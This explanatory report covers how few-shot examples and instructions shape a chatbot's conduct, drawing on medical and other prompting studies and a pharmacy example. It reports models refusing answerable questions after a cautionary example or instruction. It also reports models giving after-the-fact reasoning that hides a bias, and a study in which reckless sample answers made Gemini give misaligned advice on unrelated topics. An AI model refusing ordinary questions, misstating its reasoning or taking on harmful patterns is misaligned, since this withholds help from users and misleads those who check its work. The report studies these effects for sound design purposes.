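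This is roughly what one would expect from the argument for reasoned examples. Training on material about why to behave well carried over to new situations, while practice on similar cases didn't. But the kinds of training differed in more than whether they included reasons. For instance, the advice concerned someone else's dilemma, and the stories may have worked by giving the models a character to imitate. A prompt with three reasoned examples also influences a model much less than training does, so the study makes the argument more plausible but doesn't show that it holds for prompts.

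For a developer who uses reasoned examples, reading the reasoning that the model writes in return is only a partly reliable way to check them. Ye and Durrett found that text-davinci-001 often misstated the passage it was given. When it reasoned before answering the puzzles, only 73% of its explanations agreed with the passage. False explanations tended to come with wrong answers, so they were a useful warning sign to someone who could check the facts. But a fluent false reason might make a wrong answer more convincing to a customer who couldn't check them.

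Reasoning can also be accurate without being what led to the answer. Jo summarises several studies of this. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a bias in the prompt could push models towards a wrong answer, which the models then justified with plausible reasoning that never mentioned the bias. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that on most tasks, larger models gave less faithful accounts of how they reached their answers. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models in public use made up justifications after the fact at rates of 7% to 13% on realistic prompts.

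The pharmacy's chatbot could therefore write that it should ask a question because a cold remedy may contain ibuprofen, when it would have asked anyway because every sample answer ended with a question mark. Its written reasoning would look the same whether or not it led to the question. The developer would learn more by sending the chatbot the message about paracetamol, which needs no question, and the one about naproxen, which does.

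## What has been measured on medical questions?

People have judged models' answers more closely in medicine than in any other field. Doctors have rated whole replies for errors, omissions and possible harm. But the best-known studies of few-shot prompting in medicine mostly report exam scores. An exam question usually gives the patient's age, symptoms and test results, then a short list of options. The customer with a cold gives almost none of this, so a model that does well on the exam may still answer the customer badly.

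### Med-PaLM and the learned prompt

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, tested Flan-PaLM, a post-trained version of Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights. It scored 67.6% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, beating the previous record by 17 points. It did much worse on questions that ordinary people ask, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" Clinicians judged only 61.9% of its answers to these questions to be in line with scientific consensus, even though its prompt included examples, typically five, that clinicians had helped write.

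The researchers then made Med-PaLM by adding a learned prompt to Flan-PaLM. Each token of an ordinary prompt enters the model as a fixed list of numbers. A learned prompt consists of similar lists that don't stand for any words, and training adjusts them until the model gives answers like the samples. It makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(M) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | M, dᵢ, xᵢ ; Θ)

Here M is the learned prompt, xᵢ is a sample question, yᵢ is the clinicians' answer, and dᵢ is the ordinary prompt text between M and the question. Training changes M but not the model's weights, Θ. Med-PaLM's learned prompt was 100 tokens long, with 18,432 numbers per token, or about 1.84 million in all.

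Five clinicians wrote the sample answers, and the final set had 65 examples. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022), gives the number as 40 and describes 200 training steps with 32 examples each. With either number, training used each example about 100 times or more. A few-shot prompt shows the model each example once, in words that a developer can read and edit, so Med-PaLM's results don't show what the same examples would have done in an ordinary prompt.

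To test Med-PaLM, one panel of clinicians answered 140 new questions, and a different panel rated those answers and the two models' answers without knowing the source of each. Five people without medical training judged how helpful the answers were.

| Rating | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
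| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Helpful, according to people without medical training | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Med-PaLM came close to the clinicians on consensus and harm, but its answers included incorrect or inappropriate content far more often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but can contain more mistakes. The small rise from Flan-PaLM's 16.1% could be due to chance, since only one clinician rated each answer. The ratings also seem somewhat inconsistent. In the earlier version of the paper, raters found incorrect or inappropriate content of great clinical significance in 10.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, yet thought that only about 6% could lead to harm.

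The clinicians dropped sample questions for which they couldn't write an ideal answer, for instance because the necessary information wasn't known. This was sensible quality control, but it probably removed the examples that would have taught the model to express doubt or ask for more information. Of six sample answers from Med-PaLM in the earlier version, five include advice to see a doctor and none includes a question for the user.

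Better answers to patients didn't come with better exam scores. When Singhal and colleagues trained a learned prompt on exam questions, the model scored 67.2% on MedQA, about the same as Flan-PaLM without one. Adding reasoning to Flan-PaLM's examples didn't raise its exam scores either. It scored 60.3% on MedQA with or without the reasoning, and did slightly worse with it on two other exam sets. Flan-PaLM reached 67.6% on MedQA only when it answered each question 11 times and the researchers took the most common answer.

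Google soon switched from learned prompts to fine-tuning the model itself. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) describes this approach for Med-PaLM's successor.

### Medprompt, step by step

Medprompt gets high exam scores from a general model without any training. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, used it with GPT-4 as follows:

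1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. A program throws away the questions that GPT-4 got wrong and stores the others.
2. When a test question arrives, the program finds the five stored questions most like it. It compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
3. The program puts those five questions in the prompt, with GPT-4's reasoning and answers, and adds the test question.
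4. GPT-4 reasons and answers five times. The program shuffles the answer options each time, because GPT-4 slightly favours some positions in the list.
5. The most common of the five answers becomes the final answer.

The measure of likeness in step 2 is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA with Medprompt. It had scored 81.4% in an earlier test with five fixed examples, and Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5%. The researchers added Medprompt's parts one at a time to measure how much each contributed.

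| Part of Medprompt | Gain on MedQA |
|---|---|
| Examples | 2.2 points |
| Reasoning written by GPT-4 | 3.4 points |
| Choosing examples by similarity | about 1 point |
| Voting over shuffled options | 2.2 points |

Choosing examples similar to each question added an estimated 1.1 points. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with five fixed examples, reasoning it had written itself and no voting. Similar examples and voting together added another 3.3 points, of which voting accounts for 2.2. Nori and colleagues warn that all such figures depend on the order in which they added the parts. Still, finding similar examples for every question seems to have raised the score less than adding reasoning to the examples.

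GPT-4 also scored higher when the examples contained its own reasoning than when they contained reasoning by clinical experts (83.8%). For a question about which muscle could help correct a marathon runner's rib problem, the experts' reasoning goes almost directly to the right option, a chest muscle. GPT-4 first names the muscle mainly responsible for the movement, notes that it isn't among the options, and then explains why the chest muscle could help. The comparison isn't quite fair to the experts, because their examples came from the work on Med-PaLM 2 and weren't written for GPT-4. The greater length and detail of GPT-4's reasoning may also have mattered more than who wrote it.

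Medprompt worked about as well on questions its developers hadn't looked at. They had set aside a fifth of each medical data set until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest (91.3% against 90.6%). On eight other exam sets, including law, accounting and nursing, Medprompt beat a prompt without examples by an average of 7.3 percentage points, a gain similar to the one in medicine.

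These are all multiple-choice tests, and two of the steps depend on that. The program needs a known right answer to select which reasoning to keep, and a fixed list of options to count votes. For free text, Nori and colleagues suggest picking the reply most similar to the others, but they didn't test this. The method could easily go wrong in the pharmacy. If four of the chatbot's five replies said a cold remedy is fine and the fifth asked which remedy the customer meant, this method would discard the best reply.

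### The follow-up with o1

A year later, in *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples. It also beat GPT-4 with Medprompt on eight of the nine exam sets for which the paper reports both scores.

Five examples significantly lowered o1-preview's accuracy on MedQA. On the other exams, examples made little difference or lowered accuracy, while voting raised it on every one. A fuller description of the task helped slightly, as did telling the model to take its time, which lengthened its reasoning.

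The prompt template goes straight from each question to its answer, so the examples apparently gave only the letter of the right option. It is unclear whether examples that included reasoning would have hurt performance as much, and this is also unsettled in the wider dispute over examples for reasoning models. OpenAI also warned in its guidance at the time that too much added context could make the model perform worse.

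Nori and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may no longer be an effective way to steer reasoning models. This goes further than their results, which show only that examples didn't help o1-preview choose the right option on an exam. The model already had the medical knowledge and needed no examples to answer with a letter. An exam can't test whether examples would convey information the model lacks, such as whether a particular pharmacy wants it to ask about blood pressure.

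### What instructions do to a model's conduct

HealthBench comes closer to measuring how a model treats a patient. It contains 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria from physicians, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). A grading model checks the reply against each criterion. The grading prompt in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) shows that some criteria deduct points for bad behaviour. The survey reports that the best models doubled their average scores within a year but still did not reliably handle emergencies or ask for missing context.

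Most recent attempts to improve this kind of conduct through prompting rely on instructions. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that adding general written criteria for a good reply raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.328 to 0.445 on one part of HealthBench, and from 0.136 to 0.198 on HealthBench's hard questions. Some of that gain may come from telling the model what kind of reply the graders reward.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a small test of when models ask questions, in which three models each handled four invented patients. In 9 of the 12 conversations without a special instruction, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything. With the instruction, this happened in none, and all 12 first replies asked at least three questions about urgency, up from 8. Four patients are too few to give reliable rates, but the instruction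 produced the order the pharmacy's developer wants, with questions before advice, without using any examples.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports a much larger test of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model answered 300 medical questions, many of them missing important details, under each of two prompts. One prompt asked only for an accurate and safe answer. The other told the model to list the evidence it had and the evidence it lacked, judge whether it had enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it didn't.

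With the longer instruction, 63.8% of the models' answers included a request for missing information, up from 10.6%. The rate of potentially harmful treatment advice fell from 13.2% to 3.3%. A grading model classified 24.7% of the answers as unsafely overconfident, down from 49.3%. An answer counted as unsafely overconfident if it gave a definite diagnosis or plan on insufficient evidence without making the uncertainty clear or requesting the missing information.

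On complete cases with a known diagnosis, the same instruction reduced the models' accuracy from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5's score barely fell, but Gemini's dropped by 58 points. The small Qwen2.5 model similarly abstained too often after a single unanswerable example, so both instructions and examples can make models overcautious.

The size of the safety gain depends on the grader. Grading by a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, also showed that the instruction helped, but put the reduction at 13.1 points instead of 24.7. When doctors reviewed a sample of answers, the first grader had flagged every unsafe answer but also 45% of the safe ones. It rated 64.0% of the ordinary prompt's answers unsafe even when the case was complete. The doctors' figures can't be used directly as a correction, because a grader that always flagged 45% of safe answers could never have given a total as low as 24.7%.

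Afrasyab also used a smaller set of questions to separate the effect of the answer's layout from the effect of the instruction to hold back. Three prompts asked for the same four headings but gave different instructions for filling them in.

| Prompt | Answers graded as unsafely overconfident |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no headings | 46.7% |
| Headings, with no instruction to hold back or commit | 37.7% |
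| Headings, with an instruction to hold back if evidence is lacking | 22.9% |
| Headings, with an instruction to give a definite answer | 79.8% |

The headings alone accounted for 9.0 points of the improvement, and the instruction to hold back added another 14.8. Examples are good at showing a layout, so a sample answer with a line for missing information might produce the 9.0-point gain. But the last row shows that the same layout can accompany reckless answers. If a sample answer listed the missing evidence and still gave a firm diagnosis, a model might well copy both.

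### What examples do to it

Few studies isolate the effect of examples on a medical model's behavior. The most direct is *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026). They used GPT-4.1-mini to remove details needed to answer multiple-choice exam questions correctly, and in some versions they also added an option to abstain. They then tested many models with and without examples chosen for their similarity to the question, as in Medprompt.

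Examples made almost no difference to how often the models abstained, and telling the models to reason step by step also had little effect. Adding the option to abstain had a much larger effect, and it also changed the models' uncertainty more than removing details from the question did. Having a clear way to decline seems to have mattered more than the question being harder to answer.

This is evidence that similar examples don't help much, but it isn't evidence against using examples of abstaining. If the sample questions were ordinary exam questions with medical answers, they showed the model how to answer and gave it no reason to decline. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't ask for the missing detail.

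Agreement among repeated answers may be a better guide to when a model should withhold an answer. Singhal and colleagues had Flan-PaLM answer each MedQA question 41 times and withheld the answer when too few attempts agreed. Withholding 45% of the answers raised accuracy on the rest to 82.5%. This filter is applied outside the model, so the examples in the prompt don't have to demonstrate uncertainty.

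*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) compares prompts with different numbers of examples for triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. The average macro-F1 score across six or so mostly small models was 0.351 with no examples, 0.356 with four and 0.406 with twelve. Macro-F1 gives each category of urgency equal weight, and a perfect score is 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved steadily with more examples, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse with four than with none, and Qwen3 8B did best with four.

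A higher triage score doesn't necessarily mean safer triage. Macro-F1 doesn't account for the fact that telling someone with a heart attack to wait is more dangerous than sending someone with a cold to hospital. According to the paper, a prompt can raise the score while changing the balance between these two kinds of mistake. A developer would have to count each kind separately to see this.

Examples might also help a model choose what to ask. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) describes a system that writes follow-up questions for patients, using selected examples and a database that links symptoms to diseases. The system produced over 8% more of the reference questions than earlier methods on one benchmark, and 5% more on another. Much of this improvement probably came from the database, so the result doesn't show how well the examples would work alone.

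None of these studies had clinicians judge conversations produced by two prompts, one that stated a policy as an instruction and one that showed the same policy through examples. There is more evidence for instructions in medicine so far, but mainly because researchers have tested them more.

### Legal questions

There is even less evidence about models' conduct on legal questions. Medprompt's tests included a professional law exam, where GPT-4 again answered multiple-choice questions. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), several models did better with no examples than with one or three. The researchers suspect that legal questions differ too much for a few examples to represent them. Medprompt partly avoids this problem by choosing new examples for each question, which a fixed system prompt can't do.

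These legal tests supply the facts of the case, so a model could reason well about every case in them without ever asking for missing facts. A real client may leave out a deadline or a signed agreement without knowing that it matters, and a lawyer would ask about it before giving advice.

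## How do sets of examples go wrong, and how should one be built?

The usable evidence on sets of examples comes mostly from simpler tasks, such as sorting news articles, so a developer writing a prompt for a pharmacy can't currently look up which examples work best with real customers. Much of the evidence concerns failures, and each failure suggests something to check before a set of examples goes into a system prompt.

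### Habits that examples teach by accident

A model may copy any feature that the sample answers share, whether or not the developer intended it. GPT-3 treated sensible "How" questions as nonsense because both "How" questions in its prompt were nonsense, and Gemini 3 Pro copied whole sentences from sample reviews. Anthropic warned in its November 2025 advice that recent Claude models pay very close attention to the details of examples, so a stronger model may be no less likely to copy unintended features.

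A model may be more likely to copy from its examples if it was trained on prompts whose examples always resembled the question. *Contrast Matters* (2026) describes two cases in which a model trained this way repeated the translation from one of its examples word for word instead of translating the sentence it was given. A model trained on a mixture of similar and dissimilar examples translated the sentence. These are two anecdotes about fine-tuned models, so they show only that such copying can happen.

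A simple check is to read the sample answers without their questions. If they all open with "It depends", are three sentences long and end by recommending a pharmacist, the model is likely to answer every question that way.

The mix of answers in the examples matters too. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues reported in 2021 that GPT-3 favoured the most common answer among its examples and the answer nearest the end of the prompt. Even one example can skew a newer model's answers. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested small open models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. With no example, 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers would have had to change to get the proportions of the three answers right. After one example of "neither", that rose to about 30%, and after one example of a sentence that follows, almost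 none would have had to change. Mistral 7B showed no significant effect.

This tilt is partly rational, because a set of examples is also evidence of how common each kind of case is. Suppose one pharmacy message in ten needs a question in reply, and the wording of a new message is three times as likely in those messages as in the rest. The odds that the new message needs a question are then 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. If five of the six examples reply with a question and the model takes that as the normal rate, the odds become 3 × 5, or 15 to 1, and the probability rises to 94%.

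With an even split, the probability would still be 75%. Six examples can't represent a rate of one in ten, so balancing them only reduces the problem. An instruction can supply the missing fact that most messages need no question.

Balancing the examples also doesn't ensure that a model declines the right questions. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models on questions about radiology reports. Adding an unanswerable example to a prompt that already had answerable ones led to 272 new refusals of answerable questions across all the models. The models showed no clear tendency to refuse the questions they had answered worst. Their earlier answers to the refused questions had scored 0.70 out of 1 on average, against 0.75 for the questions they went on answering, a difference that could be due to chance. About three quarters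 of the lost answers had scored at least 0.5. One unanswerable example thus made the models more reluctant in general, as it had with the small Qwen2.5 model.

### Correct examples can mislead

A correct example can still give a model a false impression of the questions to come. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models 32 film reviews labelled positive or negative. They edited some to reverse their meaning, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and changed the labels to match. Every example was still correct, and the prompt still included an instruction to judge sentiment. The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews when the researchers picked the examples to edit at random.

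| Edited examples out of 32 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| 16 | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| 24 | 88.2% | 94.9% |
| 28 | 72.9% | 88.6% |
| 32 | 56.9% | 66.0% |

When every example contained a reversal, Llama 2 did little better than guessing. Replacing the examples with irrelevant facts, such as the sun rising in the east, did much less harm, so a lack of useful examples doesn't fully explain the poor performance. The models seem to have generalized from the examples that reviews tend to contain a reversal, and so found reversals in reviews that had none. The performance of the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models hardly changed.

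The same thing happened, more mildly, in logic puzzles. Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to all eight worked examples and shuffled the premises, without changing the reasoning or the answers. On the hard puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, while Qwen 3.5 27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%.

Developers naturally collect the messages that their chatbot got wrong, but a prompt made up entirely of such tricky cases could make a weaker model suspicious of plain questions. Including ordinary examples may reduce this problem. In the table, both models lost less than two percentage points when half of the examples were ordinary.

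### Does the order matter?

Lu and colleagues showed in 2022 that, with early models, the same examples could give results close to the best known in one order and little better than chance in another.

The effect looks smaller in newer work. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built ten sets of examples for each of several tasks and tried each set in ten orders. Accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points on average when the examples changed and 2.0 when only their order changed, so neither mattered much. The study tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 points against 2.0).

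When the model wrote out a solution instead of picking a category, the choice of examples mattered about 46% more than their order. Writing whole replies to customers is closer to that kind of task, so a developer should probably spend more time choosing examples than ordering them.

The results don't support a rule such as "put the most important example last". Qiu and colleagues varied the position of the edited reviews. When they edited 28 of the 32, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% with the edited ones at the end, nearest the question, and 70.1% with them at the start. The researchers suggest that smaller models give extra weight to later examples. But with 24 edited reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.1% when these came last and 83.4% when they came first. Qwen2.5 3B, the smallest of the three models, also did worse when they came first. These two models apparently gave more weight to earlier examples.

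A developer could also search for a good order, as Li and colleagues did by scoring random orders on practice questions and keeping the best one. For sorting tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order they found, and about 250 practice questions were enough to choose it. However, the best order for one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another set. An order tuned on this month's messages might therefore lose its advantage when customers start asking about a new topic, such as hay fever.

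Few pharmacies have 250 graded practice messages, so it makes more sense to run the same tests with the examples in a few different orders. If the replies change a lot, the set probably leaves too much unspecified, and a better example would help more than a better order.

### How many examples?

Adding more examples sometimes makes the answers worse. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four categories. The table gives the models' macro-F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

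| Model | No examples | One | Two | Five | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.746 | 0.695 |

One example substantially raised Llama 3.1 8B's low score, but with eight examples nearly all of that gain disappeared. Llama 3.3 70B had the best score of all without examples and lost 27 points with two. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o mini were too small to distinguish from chance.

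Dwivedi and Soni propose that examples interfere with a strong model's judgement. A simpler explanation for some of the drop is that two examples can't cover four categories, so a model that favours the labels it has seen would neglect the other two. Dwivedi and Soni also sorted the examples by category and used only one set of each size, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effects of their choice and order.

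Their scoring also went wrong at first. The program that read the replies gave Llama 3.3 70B a score of 0.256 with five examples, and a corrected program gave it 0.785. Their explanation for the error isn't convincing, because the original program, as printed, would have correctly read the sample reply they say it misread. The scores for that model therefore deserve some caution. Cheng and colleagues found a similar scoring error in tests of reasoned examples, so it's worth reading some raw replies before trusting any automatic score.

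Other studies also find that scores can peak and then fall, but the number of examples at which they peak varies widely. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Gemini 2.0's results on algebra levelled off at around ten examples and mostly declined beyond fifty. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), Hu, Lian and colleagues found that four small open models improved and then got worse on maths problems, while two Qwen2.5 models built for long prompts dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), GPT-4o improved and then got worse at detecting deception, while Llama 3.1 kept improving on two of the datasets. In 7 of the 15 combinations of model and task that Dikaios and colleagues tested, the best prompt had 10 or 15 examples, although they emphasise how well a few can do. On one task, Phi-4 Mini gave the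 same answer to everything until it had more than five examples.

There is no best number of examples to copy from the literature. When examples are meant to set a model's conduct, it helps to count the unwanted rules they exclude instead of the examples themselves. A sixth example that repeats the pattern of the first five excludes no new rules, and it gives the model one more text to imitate.

Anthropic's advice on how many examples to use has changed. An older, undated guide recommended three to five and added "More examples = better performance", particularly for complex tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic advised starting with one example and adding others only if the output still fell short. In October 2026, its guide recommended "a few well-crafted examples". None of these pages includes measurements, but the older claim that more examples improve performance is hard to reconcile with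 the studies above, at least as a general rule.

The guides have been more consistent about content. Both the older guide and the Anthropic guide of October 2026 recommend examples that closely match the real use, cover unusual cases, and vary enough to keep Claude from picking up unintended patterns. This advice fits the evidence on accidental habits well.

### Bad examples can spread

A careless example might spoil replies to unrelated questions as well as similar ones. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated matters. They first saw this after fine-tuning, but examples in a prompt can also cause it.

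Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether harmful text is dangerous in itself or only when a model takes it as a pattern to follow. They gave a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice at a time, either all about money or all about extreme sports. The same advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers in one condition and as extracts from documents to consult in the other. The model then answered 64 questions, many of them on other subjects.

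Presenting the advice as sample answers rather than as documents raised the share of seriously misaligned replies by 30.0 percentage points for advice about money and 31.6 for advice about sports. With documents, the share stayed below 1%. The gap appeared for all ten sets of advice in each subject, and it was nearly as large on 35 questions chosen to be unrelated to money or danger. In one case, the model told someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off the support they still had. Human judges who didn't know which condition a reply came from confirmed the difference.

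Not all models did this. Grok 4.1 had a smaller gap of 10.9 points for money, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.5 had none. In Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples, the usual size of a few-shot prompt, and weakened with more examples as the model began to refuse.

A pharmacy wouldn't deliberately write sample answers as reckless as the ones in this study. Such answers are more likely to enter a chatbot's prompt through past conversations that nobody has read. A developer should check every reply before using it as an example and should present leaflets and web pages as reference documents. The harmful answers had no such effect on Gemini when Liu and colleagues labelled them as negative examples. This is mildly reassuring for the technique in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (2024), which pairs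 a good answer with a bad one in each example and labels both.

A system message can also help. When Liu and colleagues urged Gemini to continue in the style of the harmful text, 40% to 56% of its replies were misaligned. When a system message told the model to treat that text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 replies in any of the four tests was misaligned. This is a sensible precaution but not a complete defence, because they didn't try attacks designed to get around the message.

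### Fixed or retrieved examples?

A system prompt usually contains the same examples for everyone. A program can instead search a larger collection for the examples most like each new message, as Medprompt does.

Medprompt's program compares embeddings. An older method, TF-IDF, compares words and gives rare ones more weight. If a word occurs n times in a message, and d of the N messages in the collection contain it, its weight is

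weight = n × log(N / d)

In a collection of 1,000 messages, "take" might appear in 500 and "decongestant" in 10. Each use of "take" then has a weight of log 2, or 0.7, and each use of "decongestant" a weight of log 100, or 4.6. A message about decongestants will therefore mostly match other messages about decongestants.

Evidence that retrieving examples improves answers is mixed. In Medprompt, retrieval added only about a point to GPT-4's exam score. The 2024 study of good and bad answers found no significant difference between retrieved and randomly chosen examples. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of choosing examples for classifying software requirements: at random, by embeddings and by TF-IDF. It found that too many relevant examples made some models worse. The best method used TF-IDF, controlled the mix of categories and searched for the best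 number of examples for each model. It beat the previous best result by 1%.

When examples are meant to guide a model's conduct, retrieving the ones most similar to each new question can remove the contrast that shows when not to ask for clarification. The stored messages most like an unclear question about a cold are probably other unclear questions about colds, and their answers may all ask for clarification. Close matches also make it easier for the model to copy a whole answer, and nobody can check every combination of examples in advance.

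For a handful of behaviours, a fixed set of examples seems the better starting point, since a developer can read it, balance it and test it. Retrieval makes more sense when the questions are too varied for a short list to cover, but the program should draw only on examples that someone has checked and include some from each type of answer. This is a judgement, since none of these studies compared how well fixed and retrieved examples show a chatbot when to ask a question.

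### A procedure

The evidence is strong enough to suggest what to avoid, but the full procedure below is untested. Each step includes the basis for it.

1. List the behaviours wanted, and for each one write down the most similar situation in which it would be wrong. "Ask which remedy the customer means" goes with "answer at once if they have named it". This step is judgement, but the later steps depend on it.
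2. Turn each of these contrasts into a pair of nearly identical questions with different answers. Since little else changes, few other rules can explain the difference. Experiments support this for simple tasks. In the test with storage folders, for example, one example that broke a coincidence nearly eliminated the error for similar names. Nobody has shown the same for tact or caution.
3. Balance the types of answer, and include questions that the model should simply answer. Tests show that lopsided sets can tilt a model. They don't show that a balanced set gives it good judgement.
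4. Vary the wording, length and subject, and make some of the examples ordinary. The experiment with edited reviews supports including ordinary cases. How much variety a set needs is a matter of judgement.
5. Mark the examples off from the instructions. Otherwise, the model might take a fact about a sample customer for a fact about the real one.
6. Test the prompt on new messages, and compare it with a prompt that has the instructions but no examples. Results differ so much between models that no published study can replace this step.

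Anthropic's October 2026 guide recommends putting each example between tags that identify it as an example. In November 2025, Anthropic had described such tags as less necessary for modern models and suggested that clear headings usually work as well. Neither page reports a test. Tags take almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave them out of a prompt that mixes instructions, examples and reference text.

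The markers should be the same in every example, whatever they are. In Tong and colleagues' theory, an unfamiliar label that appears identically on every example can mislead the model only once, and the evidence from the examples soon outweighs it. If each example has its own odd label, the misleading evidence can grow with the number of examples. This could easily happen in a collection that several people have written over the years, each using their own headings.

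### Six examples for the pharmacy

The pharmacy wants its chatbot to handle the message "I took ibuprofen this morning. Can I take something for my cold tonight?" The set below leaves that message out so that the message can still serve as a test. The medical content closely follows the NHS advice on ibuprofen, paracetamol and decongestants, but a pharmacist should check any such set before a chatbot uses it to answer customers.

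| Sample question | Sample answer | Rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| I had two paracetamol at lunch. Is a cold and flu sachet OK before bed? | Which sachet do you have? Some contain paracetamol, so you could end up taking too much. A pharmacist can check if the label isn't clear. | Answer every question straight away |
| I had two paracetamol at lunch. Is ibuprofen OK before bed? | Yes, you can take them together if ibuprofen normally suits you. Keep to the dose on the packet. | Ask whenever someone wants to combine medicines |
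| how many 200mg ibuprofen can i have in a day, im 34 | For most 200 mg tablets, the limit is six in 24 hours. Check your packet in case yours are different. | Ask whenever someone mentions a dose |
| how many 200mg ibuprofen can my daughter have in a day | How old is she? The adult limit doesn't apply to children. | Answer whenever the question names the medicine and its strength |
| The ibuprofen strip is empty and I think my little boy has eaten them! | Get emergency medical help now, and take the packet with you. | Ask whenever a fact is missing |
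| I'm on blood pressure tablets but I can't remember which. Can I use a decongestant? | I can't tell whether that's safe for you. Please ask a pharmacist or your doctor before you take one. | Ask a question back whenever the answer is uncertain |

The two questions about paracetamol at lunch differ only in what the customer wants to take next, so length, tone, time of day and the mention of paracetamol can't account for their different answers. The two questions about the daily limit differ mainly in who will take the tablets. In each pair, only one customer has supplied the fact that decides the answer.

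The examples about the empty strip and the forgotten blood pressure tablets show the model when not to ask a clarifying question. In the first, the parent hasn't said how many tablets are missing or how old the boy is, but asking would waste time. In the second, the customer has already said that they don't know the missing fact, so asking for it would be pointless.

Two of the six answers give the information directly, two ask a clarifying question, one tells the parent to get emergency help and one refers the customer to someone else. If nearly all real messages are plain questions, this set still makes ambiguous and high-stakes messages look too common. The accompanying instruction should therefore say that most messages need no clarifying question. It could also state the general rule, which is to ask only when the answer depends on something the customer can supply and there is time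 to wait for it.

The tests of URIAL suggest that at least one example should continue past the first reply. The question about the daughter is a good candidate. The customer could reply that she is 24, and the assistant could then give the adult limit of six tablets, which would also show the model why the question was worth asking.

The table keeps each pair together for human readers. In the prompt, it would be safer to separate the answers that ask a question and to end with an ordinary answer, such as the one about the adult limit. This advice is a judgement call, because the effect of position varies so much between models.

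The set still leaves some rules open. Every unclear question in the set is risky, so the model might ask about harmless ambiguities as well. A British customer who asks "Can I take ibuprofen with my tea?" could mean a drink or an evening meal, but the difference hardly matters, so the chatbot shouldn't ask which. A seventh example could show this, but it would be better to test first whether the model gets such questions wrong.

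### Testing the set

The original message about the cold is a good first test because it involves a different painkiller from the one in the sachet example. If the reply warns about taking too much paracetamol, the model has copied the example.

Other tests should cover borderline cases for the rule, such as a customer who takes naproxen and wants "something" for a headache, or one who asks about tea. Some messages should come after the chatbot has answered ten plain questions in a row, since its earlier replies also act as examples. Most of the test messages should be ordinary, ideally from real customers.

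A prompt without examples may work as well as one with them. In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, a system prompt made models abstain more often without significantly reducing how often they answered questions that deserved an answer. If an instruction does as well as the six examples, it is shorter and gives the model less to copy.

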